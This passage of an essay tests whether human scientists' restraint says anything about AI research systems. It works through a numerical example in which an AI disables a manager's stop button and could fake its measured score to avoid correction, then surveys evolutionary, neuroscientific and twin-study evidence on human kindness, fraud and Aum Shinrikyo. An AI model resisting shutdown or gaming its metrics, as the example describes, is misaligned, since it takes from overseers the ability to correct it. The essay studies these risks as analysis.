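This is 0.5 for one test, about 0.909 for ten and about 0.990 for a hundred. After day 10, a manager reviews the project and has a 20% chance of stopping it. The system could also spend day 1 removing the manager's ability to stop the project, which would leave 99 days for tests.

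1. If the system cares only about today's test, the review makes no difference to it.
2. Once its goal covers the whole project, a stop on day 10 lowers the expected result from 0.990 to 0.909. The incentive to keep running appears at this step, and nobody gave the system a wish to survive.
3. The incentive can affect behaviour once the system has an action that prevents the stop and can predict what that action does. Leaving the manager alone gives 0.2 × 0.909 + 0.8 × 0.990, or about 0.974. Disabling the stop gives 99/100, or 0.990.
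4. With nothing else to weigh, the system disables the stop. It would do so for any chance of being stopped above about 0.12%.

The same reasoning applies to resources. Suppose the system could spend ten days obtaining a second testing machine and then run two tests a day instead of one. If we ignore the manager, a project of T days would yield 2(T − 10) tests with the second machine and T without it, so the machine is worth getting if the project lasts more than 20 days.

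Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the result depends on each:

| Change to the example | Expected result if it leaves the manager alone | Expected result if it disables the stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| The project lasts only 10 days | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| It can choose only which sample to test | 0.974 | Not possible |
| Its goal subtracts 0.05 for disabling the stop | 0.974 | 0.940 |
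| It has a 10% chance of being caught and ending with a score of 0 | 0.974 | 0.891 |

LeCun and Zador relied on several of these changes in the Facebook discussion. LeCun said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to preserve itself disappears and anyone can turn it off. That is correct for short errands, but a research programme may take years, and the system would have a reason to stay on during that time.

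Zador objected that attacking people is a poor strategy for any robot that isn't omnipotent, because people retaliate. The last row of the table supports him. With a 20% chance of being stopped, a risk of being caught above about 1.6% is enough to make the system leave the manager alone. But this protection depends on the system being likely to fail, so it weakens as the system becomes more capable. Zador added that an omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

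LeCun's most important answer was that builders would put safeguards in the objective, as carmakers fit brakes. A penalty of 0.05 is enough here and would be in many similar cases. The difficulty is stating what should trigger it. A penalty for disabling the stop does not cover flattering the manager or leaving bad news out of the report. Because the goal is a *measured* score, a system with access to the database could also enter a score of 1 on the first day and then try to prevent anyone from correcting it. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to add them all to an objective.

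Russell and LeCun also drew opposite lessons from Facebook's ranking software, which maximised clicks until Facebook changed it. Russell thought this showed that clever people do put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun thought it showed that they notice and change it. Both readings are fair, but Facebook's software had no plan for keeping its old objective. In the example, the manager's job is to make the same kind of correction, and the system there gains by preventing it.

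### What each side has to show

The example shows that some goals create an incentive to resist people when the system plans over a long horizon, has a wide range of actions, and has no effective constraint on its means. It does not show whether real research systems meet those conditions. Turner later cautioned against assuming that a system has such a goal at all. Rewarding a system for high scores during training does not mean that it will plan to maximise scores, because reward changes the system's internal workings and it may end up pursuing something else. Its goal might be milder than the reward suggests, or stranger.

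To defend the counter, an optimist has to show that valuable research doesn't require this kind of planning. Ngo tried to do this by imagining an agent that had trained only on short experiments and lost track of longer ones. Yudkowsky replied that, as he remembered it, the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase. Handling a longer text is much easier than pursuing a goal for longer, so the example doesn't refute Ngo, but it does suggest that training an agent on short tasks doesn't guarantee it will plan only over short periods.

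LeCun claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. Orangutans are a poor test, because an animal that can't work out how domination would serve its other aims has no such subgoal to act on. Human scientists can work it out and rarely act on it, but the prosocial values cited in the shared-values reply could explain their restraint, so the evidence from scientists has the same confound as the original analogy.

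The pessimist has to show that an AI's planning extends beyond its task. In the example it does, but only because "disable the stop" was put on the list of actions. A chess program plans many moves ahead but never considers being unplugged, because its only options are chess moves. Barnett and Gillen's argument from novel obstacles would extend the planning to human interference, but only if the system had some understanding of its own situation. Ngo thought an AI was unlikely to develop a model of itself without strong pressure in training. Yudkowsky feared that one could arise unnoticed if it was even slightly useful. Such a model would be useful to an AI that runs a laboratory, orders equipment and answers a manager's emails.

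The question was still unsettled in 2026. Chilson (2026) wrote in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* that Yudkowsky and Soares make an extraordinary claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and support it with a "daisy chain" of arguments instead of extraordinary evidence. This criticism has some force against examples like the one above, which are only as good as their assumptions. But according to an article quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), Bengio told a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them drives and desires. On this view, an AI can acquire drives from having a goal, even though it didn't evolve.

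In 2018 Pinker wrote that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. By October 2026 interviewers were asking LeCun about AI agents that had gone rogue. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried about extinction. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he blamed the incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents. A leak explains how an agent could get out, but not why it did. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that a few days later in Seoul, LeCun called AI takeover science fiction and said that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided that developers set proper safety standards. That condition matters for the safe-scientist analogy because jets are safe as a result of a great deal of engineering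 work. LeCun's position, like his safeguard terms in 2019, amounts to confidence that the corresponding work on AI will succeed.

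## How people come to care about others

The shared-values reply assumes that a human brain and upbringing usually produce prosocial values. Supporting this assumption requires evidence that people care about others, not only that they help them, because someone who helps only for personal benefit will stop when the benefit ends. The values also have to come from something other than intelligence, or any AI clever enough to do research would have them too.

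### Why selection favoured helping

Helping costs the helper something, so it is not obvious why natural selection would favour it. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition:

rb > c

Here c is the expected number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the expected number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of the gene from a recent shared ancestor. It is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

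Suppose a woman gives away food in a hungry season, which lowers her expected number of children by 0.3 and raises the recipient's by one. If the recipient is her sister, rb is 0.5, which is more than 0.3, so the gene gains the equivalent of 0.2 of her own children. If the recipient is a cousin, rb is only 0.125 and the gene loses. The gene would gain only if the gift gave the cousin more than 2.4 extra children.

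Unrelated people can gain by taking turns, as the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971. Take the same costs and benefits, and let w be the chance that two people meet again after each meeting. Two people who always help each other earn b − c per meeting, for a total of (b − c)/(1 − w) on average. Someone who takes the help and gives none gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping wins when

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to wb > c

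With the figures above, the pair must be more than 30% likely to meet again. At 90%, helping earns 7 and cheating earns 1.

Reputation can also support cooperation between people who may never meet again. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the mathematician Martin Nowak gives the condition for this as qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing how the other person has treated people before, b is the benefit to the person helped, and c is what the helper gives up.

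Punishment can sustain cooperation in groups. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play an investment game in groups of four. Each player had 20 units of money, and each unit put into a shared project paid 0.4 to every member of the group. The group therefore received 1.6 per unit, but the contributor lost 0.6, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. In one version, players could then spend one unit to take three from someone else. A player who kept all 20 units saved 12, but would lose 18 if the other three each spent two units on punishment. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody could benefit later from punishing a partner. About 84% of the students still punished someone at least once, and players contributed much more when punishment was possible.

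These models explain why selection would favour helpful behaviour, but the motive behind it could still be selfish. Someone who judged their own interests perfectly would do at least as well by helping only when they benefited. Perhaps people evolved to like others because nobody can calculate that well, just as they evolved to be curious instead of having to work out what knowledge is worth. People may also prefer partners whose kindness doesn't depend on a calculation. Both ideas are plausible, but neither follows from the inequalities. The inequalities also favour kindness only to relatives, to partners and in front of people who will talk about it.

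### Innate rewards for other people's feelings

Genes can't specify in advance which people somebody will love. They build a brain, and the child then has to learn who their mother is. So an account of value formation has to explain how a few inherited circuits could lead a person to care about individuals and ideas that none of their ancestors encountered.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a mechanism by which people come to care about others. He divides the brain into a learned part, which learns from scratch and includes the cortex and amygdala, and an inherited part, which is wired by genes and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The inherited part contains the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, but it has almost no knowledge of the world. The learned part may represent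 the fact that a friend is disappointed, but it does so with a pattern of activity whose meaning differs from one brain to the next, and the inherited part has no way to interpret that pattern.

Byrnes thinks the brain gets round this in several steps. Suppose Ann meets her friend Zoe.

1. Ann's brainstem has crude detectors for human faces, voices and eye contact. When they fire, they set a signal that amounts to "I am thinking about a person".
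2. Other circuits learn to predict that signal. After some experience, merely thinking about Zoe can set it.
3. For a fraction of a second, the signal turns Ann's attention away from her own bodily feelings. Any feeling that her cortex represents at that moment is therefore one that she associates with Zoe.
4. Ann's brain has already learned, from her own case, which patterns in the cortex go with pleasure and which with distress. It applies the same reading to the pattern for Zoe.
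5. If Ann's brain has Zoe down as a friend, Zoe's apparent pleasure produces a reward and her apparent distress a penalty. If Zoe is an enemy, the signs are reversed. The more important the encounter feels, the larger the effect.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the resulting rewards into four groups, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is also thinking about oneself. From Ann's side they are:

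| | Zoe's attention is elsewhere | Zoe's attention is on Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe is a friend | Sympathy Reward: Ann wants Zoe to be happy | Approval Reward: Ann wants Zoe to think well of her |
| Zoe is an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: Ann enjoys Zoe's suffering | Provocation Reward: Ann wants to pick a fight |

A single circuit can give a person, Ann, both compassion and a wish for approval because it fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with her or says hello. The other person is usually thinking about Ann at those moments, so she learns to want people to feel good *about her*.

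Byrnes points out that Sympathy Reward, which seems to fully support the shared-values reply, also gives people a reason to look away from suffering. Ann can escape the penalty for Zoe's distress by helping Zoe, by thinking about something else, or by deciding that Zoe is an enemy or hardly a person. He finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend than that they look away, and thinks part of the explanation is that they like to see themselves as compassionate. On his account, then, much of what people credit to sympathy comes from Approval Reward.

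### Approval when nobody is watching

A wish for approval seems to give people no reason to behave well in private, so it looks like a poor basis for decency. Byrnes's answer to this objection depends on a claim about where the brain generalises.

Byrnes uses spiders to explain how imagined approval can be rewarding. The brainstem can detect a large spider in view, but no inherited circuit can detect one behind the sofa. If only a spider in view produced a penalty, a person could feel better by shutting their eyes, and would soon learn that hidden spiders are harmless. People don't learn this, so Byrnes infers that the brain first learns which *thoughts* go with spiders, and that those thoughts then trigger the penalty themselves. He thinks approval works the same way. Imagining that a friend is impressed produces a fainter version of the reward for impressing the friend in person, and a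 person can get that fainter reward at any time.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), he guesses that a typical person might do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and identifies the feeling as pride. Someone whose friends admire honesty gets a small reward for an honest act that nobody sees, because they imagine how those friends would react. The habit also affects which desires people see as their own. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers, he'll tend to say he skipped his walk because he is addicted to a silly book, but if they admire readers, he'll tend to say that restlessness kept him from reading.

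In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes contrasts Approval Reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. If someone secretly pressed a reward button each time they noticed a robot following the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to want to be seen following them, and to deceive people where that worked. Approval Reward is different because it responds to thoughts as well as behaviour. A person planning a secret theft can hide the plan from their friends, but their own reward function still responds to it. Whether machines will have anything similar is a separate question.

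Byrnes thinks Approval Reward discourages secret wrongdoing, perhaps only very slightly, but he does not claim that it makes people incorruptible. He compares its effect to feeling nervous about a giant spider in a sealed box despite knowing that it can't get out. The feeling may fade once a person has broken a rule several times without consequences. It also depends on whose approval the person wants. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, and a person who admires ruthless people can take pride in being ruthless. Powerful people can surround themselves with admirers. So Approval Reward explains why people follow norms, but it also makes a scientist's restraint depend partly on having decent friends and heroes.

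Byrnes says he is very confident of the broad division between learned and inherited parts of the brain, but he calls his specific accounts of social instincts speculative. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that are supposed to mark a person as friend or enemy. The claim that people enjoy imagined approval does not depend on the circuit he proposes to explain it.

Daniel Sznycer, Leda Cosmides and colleagues asked people in 16 cultures how much they would value someone who had done various things, and asked others how proud they would feel to have done them. The University of California, Santa Barbara reported that the two sets of answers matched closely in every culture. Estrada, writing for the same university, quotes Sznycer calling pride an "internal reward" that draws people towards acts others value. The study recorded how people expected to feel, so it can't show what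 happens in the brain.

Iacoviello and Spears, in *Playing to the gallery*, also tested whether an imagined audience changes what people do. They ran three studies, with 814 participants in total, in which people belonged to groups that meant nothing outside the experiment. People usually favour their own group even then. Participants who imagined the reaction of an outsider who believed in equality did so less than those who imagined nobody in particular or members of their own group. The imagined outsider had no power over them, which fits Byrnes's account. The difference between audiences fits his warning that the result depends on who the imagined person is.

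But people may not need a reward for meeting expectations. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) distinguish reputation-seeking, which gives someone a reason only to *appear* to follow norms, from a "sense of should", a felt obligation to do what others expect without aiming at any reward. Byrnes could reply that people can work for a reward without aiming at it, as they do when they eat because the food looks good. The two accounts differ on whether the sense of obligation would survive if meeting expectations never felt good, and everyday behaviour can't easily settle that. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes another possibility, that people have mechanisms specialised for norms, which lead them to learn the local rules, follow them and want to punish those who break them.

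Punishment is hard to explain with Byrnes's simpler account. A commenter on *Social drives 2* pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody could have learned this. Byrnes accepted the point and proposed an earlier stage in which anger has nothing to do with norms. For example, two sisters might get angry because one wants pizza, the other wants sushi, and each is making the other's evening worse. Once everyone has seen that people get angry at whatever they think is bad, a person can use anger to show what they stand for. This would explain how punishment began, though Byrnes says he hasn't worked out exactly how a rival comes to count as an enemy.

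### A child and a friend's smile

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, starts from a much simpler reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, illustrates the theory with a friend's smile.

When a child tells her friend a joke and he smiles, a crude inherited circuit responds to the smile and produces a reward. Her brain then has to work out what led to the reward, a step known as credit assignment, and it strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as "tell him a joke" or "go and sit with him". After hundreds of such moments, she has a cluster of habits and plans that become active when he is around and push her towards being with him and pleasing him. Pope and Turner call this cluster a shard. Her taste for apple juice is another shard. *Shard Theory*, a later review of the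 idea, retells their example of a baby who learns to grab a juice pouch, then to look for one, and then to work out where one might be.

This explains how reward-based learning, which looks selfish, could produce unselfish values. The child was thinking about her friend when she was rewarded, so credit assignment strengthened thoughts about him and not thoughts about reward. As a result, she wants his company. If someone offered her a wire in the brain that would set off the same reward without him, she would have no particular reason to accept, and her friendship would give her a reason to refuse because she would see less of him.

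How strongly a shard influences someone also depends on the situation. Most people would ruin a good pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner's explanation is that people learned to help children in situations that were nearly all face to face, and hearing about a distant child is not much like those situations.

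They described their detailed story as speculation. They did not claim to know how the brain penalises someone for sending an embarrassing text message, which no inherited circuit could recognise. They also set aside moral reasoning and the values people take from their culture by imitation. These are large gaps in an account of how people become decent, and *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* could help fill one of them. It argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this started the process by which groups pass on their norms.

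### Where the two accounts disagree

Byrnes, Pope and Turner all think that the brain learns its concepts from scratch and that genes shape values mainly through a reward function. But in *6 reasons*, Byrnes lists shard theory among explanations of human restraint that he finds "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying".

Shard theorists and Byrnes disagree about what keeps a value in place. Suppose the child grows up and gives money anonymously to strangers. According to shard theory, her generosity may last because it has become part of how she makes decisions, and she can even protect it by avoiding situations that would weaken it. Byrnes thinks that the brain keeps updating its desires, and that a desire soon disappears once it stops predicting reward. In his view, she keeps giving because she still gets a reward each time, from imagining the strangers' relief or her friends' admiration.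 No existing drug removes Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward while leaving everything else alone, but if one did, Byrnes should expect her generosity to fade, while a shard theorist could expect it to last much longer.

They also differ on whether people want their values to stay the same. Pope and Turner argue that someone who cares about others will refuse a pill that makes murder seem more acceptable, because the result would be bad by their present values. Byrnes notes that people are often happy for their values to change as they grow up, and attributes this to Approval Reward, which makes a person whose friends admire open-mindedness want to be open-minded. Both observations are true of ordinary people, so they don't favour either theory.

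Both accounts imply that a brain that learns just as well but has a different reward function would end up with different values. This agreement is more useful to the shared-values reply than the disagreement between them. Shard theorists draw hopeful conclusions about AI from their theory, but these are about how someone might supply suitable rewards, and they don't imply that learning ability alone would produce kindness.

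### The objection from behaviour genetics

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller accused shard theory of treating the mind as nearly a blank slate. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cited heritability estimates of about 40% for political values and for the main personality traits. He also cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million twin pairs, in which the average heritability was 49%. Growing up in the same family usually made little difference. He argued that genes should matter less and families more if values came from experience and a few crude rewards that everyone shares.

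Miller also disputed the claim that genes cannot reach the concepts a brain learns. He argued that genes build a spine or an inner ear without first scanning a finished one, so they could build a value too. But a spine forms in the same place in everyone, so genes can act on it there, while the pattern that stands for "my friend" could form almost anywhere in the cortex. Inherited social motives may still exist, but someone has to explain how they could work, and Byrnes's circuit is an attempt to do so.

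The heritability figures are weaker evidence against shard theory than they look. Skill at mathematics is heritable too, although evolution did not hard-code algebra. Genes can affect how strongly a reward fires, how fast a person learns or which situations they seek out, and under shard theory any of these effects would make values heritable. One shard theorist, replying to Miller, guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. We can also learn little about the influence of culture from the finding about families, because most twin studies compare people who grew up in the same culture.

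More basically, Miller's commenters objected that the statistic could not support his inference. Fuentes and Bird (2022) similarly argue that heritability does not measure how much nature contributes relative to nurture. For example, nearly everyone has ten fingers because genes build hands that way, but the heritability of finger number is low because many of the people with fewer lost them in accidents. Likewise, a capacity for sympathy could be almost entirely innate and still show low heritability if nearly everyone had it to the same degree. Miller's evidence does count against the view that parents can give a child whatever values they like, but it leaves open whether genes influence values through crude rewards or through something more elaborate.

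### What small children do

If people have an innate tendency to help, it should appear before anyone could have taught them much. *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) tested 24 children aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult stranger had a small problem. For example, he dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it, or bumped into a cupboard door with his arms full of magazines. In matched control situations he had no problem, for instance because he had thrown the peg down on purpose. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, and in six of the ten situations the children helped reliably more often than in the controls. When they helped, 84% of the time they did so within ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or mentioned the problem. He gave no reward or praise. Three young chimpanzees raised by humans also handed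 over objects that a person was reaching for, but they did not reliably help with the other problems.

In a later experiment by the same researchers, 20-month-olds who received a toy for helping later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing. This suggests that they had not been helping in order to get something. It doesn't prove that the motive is innate, because by 18 months a child has already seen many smiles from pleased adults, and according to shard theory that experience would produce helping.

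Studies of younger infants would be better evidence. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom had babies watch a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. If babies chose at random, at least 26 of the 28 would choose the helper in about one in 660,000 repeats of the experiment, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. The finding became famous as a sign that people are born with the beginnings of a moral sense.

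According to the project description for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the original laboratory repeated the result in 2010 and an independent one did so in 2018, but three other teams tried and failed. One of those teams, led by Damian Scarf, suggested in 2012 that the babies simply liked the way the climber bounced when it reached the top.

ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run infant studies together, then organised a much larger test, in which Hamlin took part. The 37 laboratories registered their plan in advance and tested 1,018 babies between about five and a half and ten and a half months old, 567 of whom gave usable data. Of the babies who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper, about what chance would give. In a comparison version where the characters pushed an object without eyes, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up, which was not reliably different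 from chance either.

The published *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop. The babies watched videos, but those in 2007 saw a live puppet show, so a live show might still produce the effect. Even so, the 2007 result is no longer firm evidence for an inborn moral sense. The finding that toddlers help others is much more secure, and it leaves more room for learning as an explanation.

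### What twins and adopted children add

Researchers use twin studies to investigate why some people behave worse than others. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so greater similarity in behaviour between identical twins suggests a genetic influence. In a 2002 meta-analysis of 51 twin and adoption studies, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman attributed 41% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genes, 16% to surroundings that siblings share, and 43% to everything else, including measurement error. With these estimates, the correlation in antisocial behaviour between twins raised together would be about 0.57 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins.

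Later work found that how much genes and surroundings matter depends on the kind of behaviour. S. Alexandra Burt's 2009 meta-analysis put the genetic share at about 65% for aggression and 48% for rule-breaking such as theft and truancy. Shared surroundings mattered mainly for rule-breaking. In a 2005 study, Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins. Among children with serious behaviour problems, they estimated the genetic influence at 81% for those who were also callous and showed little guilt, and at 30% for those without these traits. An inherited lack of concern for others seems to be one route to bad behaviour, but other routes depend more on what happens to the child.

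DNA evidence is a reason for some caution about these numbers. Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues (2022) studied antisocial behaviour in more than 80,000 people and found that common genetic variants together accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. Rare variants may explain some of the gap, or twin studies may overstate the influence of genes. Genes can also act through upbringing. Byrnes suggests that an innate disposition may lead a child to have particular experiences, which then shape the adult. For example, a fearless toddler who ignores scolding has a different childhood from a timid one, even with the same parents.

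Hardly any children in twin studies grow up without a real upbringing, so these studies can't show what happens to a child who does. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children who had lacked one before they were adopted. After Romania's communist government fell in 1989, British families adopted children from its orphanages, where many had lived with little food, few toys and almost no individual attention. The researchers compared 165 Romanian adoptees, most of them from institutions, with 52 children adopted within Britain before they were six months old. How long a child had spent in an orphanage depended largely on the child's age when adoption became possible, and much less on what the child was like. This makes it easier to attribute differences between the children to the orphanage.

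Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported in 2017 how the adoptees were doing as young adults. Those who had left before six months of age were about as well off as the British adoptees. Many of those who had stayed longer still had problems, including difficulty paying attention, autism-like traits and a tendency to be too familiar with strangers. About a fifth of this group had been free of problems at every assessment. The group also had much higher rates of low intelligence scores in childhood, but those rates had fallen to normal by adulthood.

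The adoptees therefore recovered in general intelligence while some of their social difficulties remained, which is evidence that the two can develop separately. But being too friendly with strangers is not the same as not caring about them, and the study mostly measured things other than kindness. An experiment in Bucharest provides more direct evidence. Researchers randomly assigned 136 young children from institutions to foster care or to the usual arrangements. When Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues assessed the children at around age twelve, they found that boys in the foster-care group were less callous than boys in the other group, but found no such difference among girls. So upbringing can affect concern for others, at least in boys and when the alternative is severe neglect. It seems to matter less in ordinary families, perhaps because nearly all provide enough care for the innate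 part to work.

### Intelligence without concern for others

Psychopathy is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the hope that intelligence brings kindness. It is a pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, lack of remorse and impulsive behaviour. Estimates of how common it is vary with the measure used. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of the general adult population and estimated a prevalence of 4.5% overall, but only 1.2% in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, an assessment based on an interview and records. Psychopathy is also a matter of degree, so any percentage depends on where researchers draw the line.

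Among humans, intelligence is only very weakly related to psychopathy. A 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07, which means that a person one standard deviation above average in psychopathy would be expected to score about one IQ point below average. If kindness grew out of intelligence, psychopathic people should be much less intelligent than others.

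Byrnes's account predicts that Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward can be weak in someone whose hunger, curiosity and ability to learn are normal. He suspects that the people popularly called sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal, which would weaken both rewards because arousal multiplies the effect of other people's feelings in his proposed circuit. This is his own conjecture, and he thinks others with the same diagnosis mainly have a problem with anger.

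In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he adds that such people often still want to dominate, because wanting to be feared comes from a different source than wanting to be admired. People who have lost most of their kindness often remain ambitious. An AI might have neither trait, but psychopathy gives no reason to hope that a mind without human kindness would also lack human ambition.

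Psychopathy also poses a difficulty for the shared-values reply. If 1.2% of scientists were psychopathic, a million scientists would include about 12,000 people with little concern for anyone else. Such scientists haven't caused a catastrophe either, and they are probably restrained by something other than love for the people around them.

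## How much of scientists' safety comes from limited power and institutions

A scientist who cared about nobody would still find it hard to do enormous harm. He would need sleep, money and help, other people would be watching him, and the police could arrest him. Perhaps scientists in general are safe for these reasons. If so, their values matter less than the shared-values reply implies.

It is hard to tell the two explanations apart. Accidents aside, a catastrophe requires someone to attempt something terrible and to succeed:

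risk = chance of trying × chance that an attempt succeeds

Values make scientists less likely to try to cause a catastrophe, while restraints deter attempts and make them less likely to succeed. History lets us estimate only the product of the chance of trying and the chance of success. Suppose a scientist's risk of causing a catastrophe over a career is one in a million. Perhaps one scientist in 1,000 would try and one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, or perhaps one in 10 would try and one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. If half of all attempts succeeded instead, the risk would be one in 2,000 in the first case and one in 20 in the second. So the more that restraints explain scientists' safety, the less we know about what scientists would do without them.

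### What holds back a scientist who does not care

Several restraints would work even on someone with no concern for others:

- A scientist has one body and perhaps forty working years. Nobody has time to master every skill that a large project needs, and illness or arrest can end the work.
- Large projects need colleagues and money. Any colleague may ask awkward questions, refuse to help or go to the police, and a funder can stop paying.
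- Other experts review papers and grant applications, and ethics committees must approve most research on people before it starts. This obliges scientists to explain their plans to someone who can say no, but it does little about plans they keep secret.
- The law threatens punishment afterwards, which works on people who have something to lose.
- A reputation takes years to build and a single proven fraud can destroy it. Scientists need a good one to get jobs and collaborators.
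- Rivals of roughly equal ability can notice what a laboratory or a country is doing, and can defend themselves.

The threat of punishment can deter a completely selfish planner, as the risk of being caught did in the solar-cell example. But apart from the limits of one body and one lifetime, these restraints depend on other people who disapprove of the harm and can act.

### Everyday misconduct

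Scientific fraud is a small-scale test of how scientists behave when cheating is easy and detection unlikely. Daniele Fanelli's *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) combined earlier surveys. About 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data or results at least once. Up to a third admitted to other questionable practices, such as dropping data points on a gut feeling. When asked about their colleagues, about 14% reported falsification.

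The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, which Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues published in 2022, estimated from 6,813 responses that 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified it. About half said they often engaged in at least one questionable practice. Because people may not admit to fraud even in an anonymous survey, the survey used a method in which chance sometimes determines the answer, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the respondent committed fraud. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

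In the Dutch survey, researchers who agreed more strongly with scientific norms reported less misconduct, and so did those who thought reviewers were likely to detect it. The association was somewhat stronger for detection (an odds ratio of 0.62, against 0.79 for norms), but the margins of error overlap. These are correlations between self-reported answers, so they are weak evidence about how much values or the risk of detection keep researchers honest.

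The figures show that a fair number of people with ordinary values break a central rule of their profession when it suits them. They don't mean that one scientist in twelve would commit an atrocity, because fraud is mild compared with mass murder and its victims are hard to picture. But more than nine in ten apparently did not fabricate or falsify anything, although many could probably have got away with it, so fear of detection is unlikely to explain all of their honesty.

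Cases of deliberate mass harm are much rarer. We can't use them to estimate how many scientists would be willing to take part in one, because people remember them for the harm, but we can see which restraints failed.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. By then the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan and was spending millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and one of the men who released the sarin was a heart surgeon.

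The sect became violent gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident, and the leader, Shoko Asahara, had the body burned in secret. The next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier, and made leaving harder because those involved were now criminals. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks. Others helped, often without knowing what they were helping to make.

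Asahara taught first that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. People had joined because they wanted purpose and a spiritual life, so they probably did not all lack concern for others from the start. More likely, their concern narrowed to the sect and its mission. By the time they moved from single murders to mass attacks, moral inhibition seems to have done little to restrain them.

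Lack of skill limited the harm more than conscience did. The sect Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to spread biological agents but apparently injured nobody. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes the failure of such a rich and highly motivated group as a sign that biological weapons are harder to make than many people claim.

Law enforcement also helped, partly by luck. In 1990 police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, and the sect dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. It resumed the work two years later. When neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, police took samples but did not test them until after the underground attack. The arrests that ended the programme also came only after the attack.

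A restraint that consists of incompetence is no comfort about research AI, because the safe-scientist analogy is about systems that are good at research.

### Biopreparat

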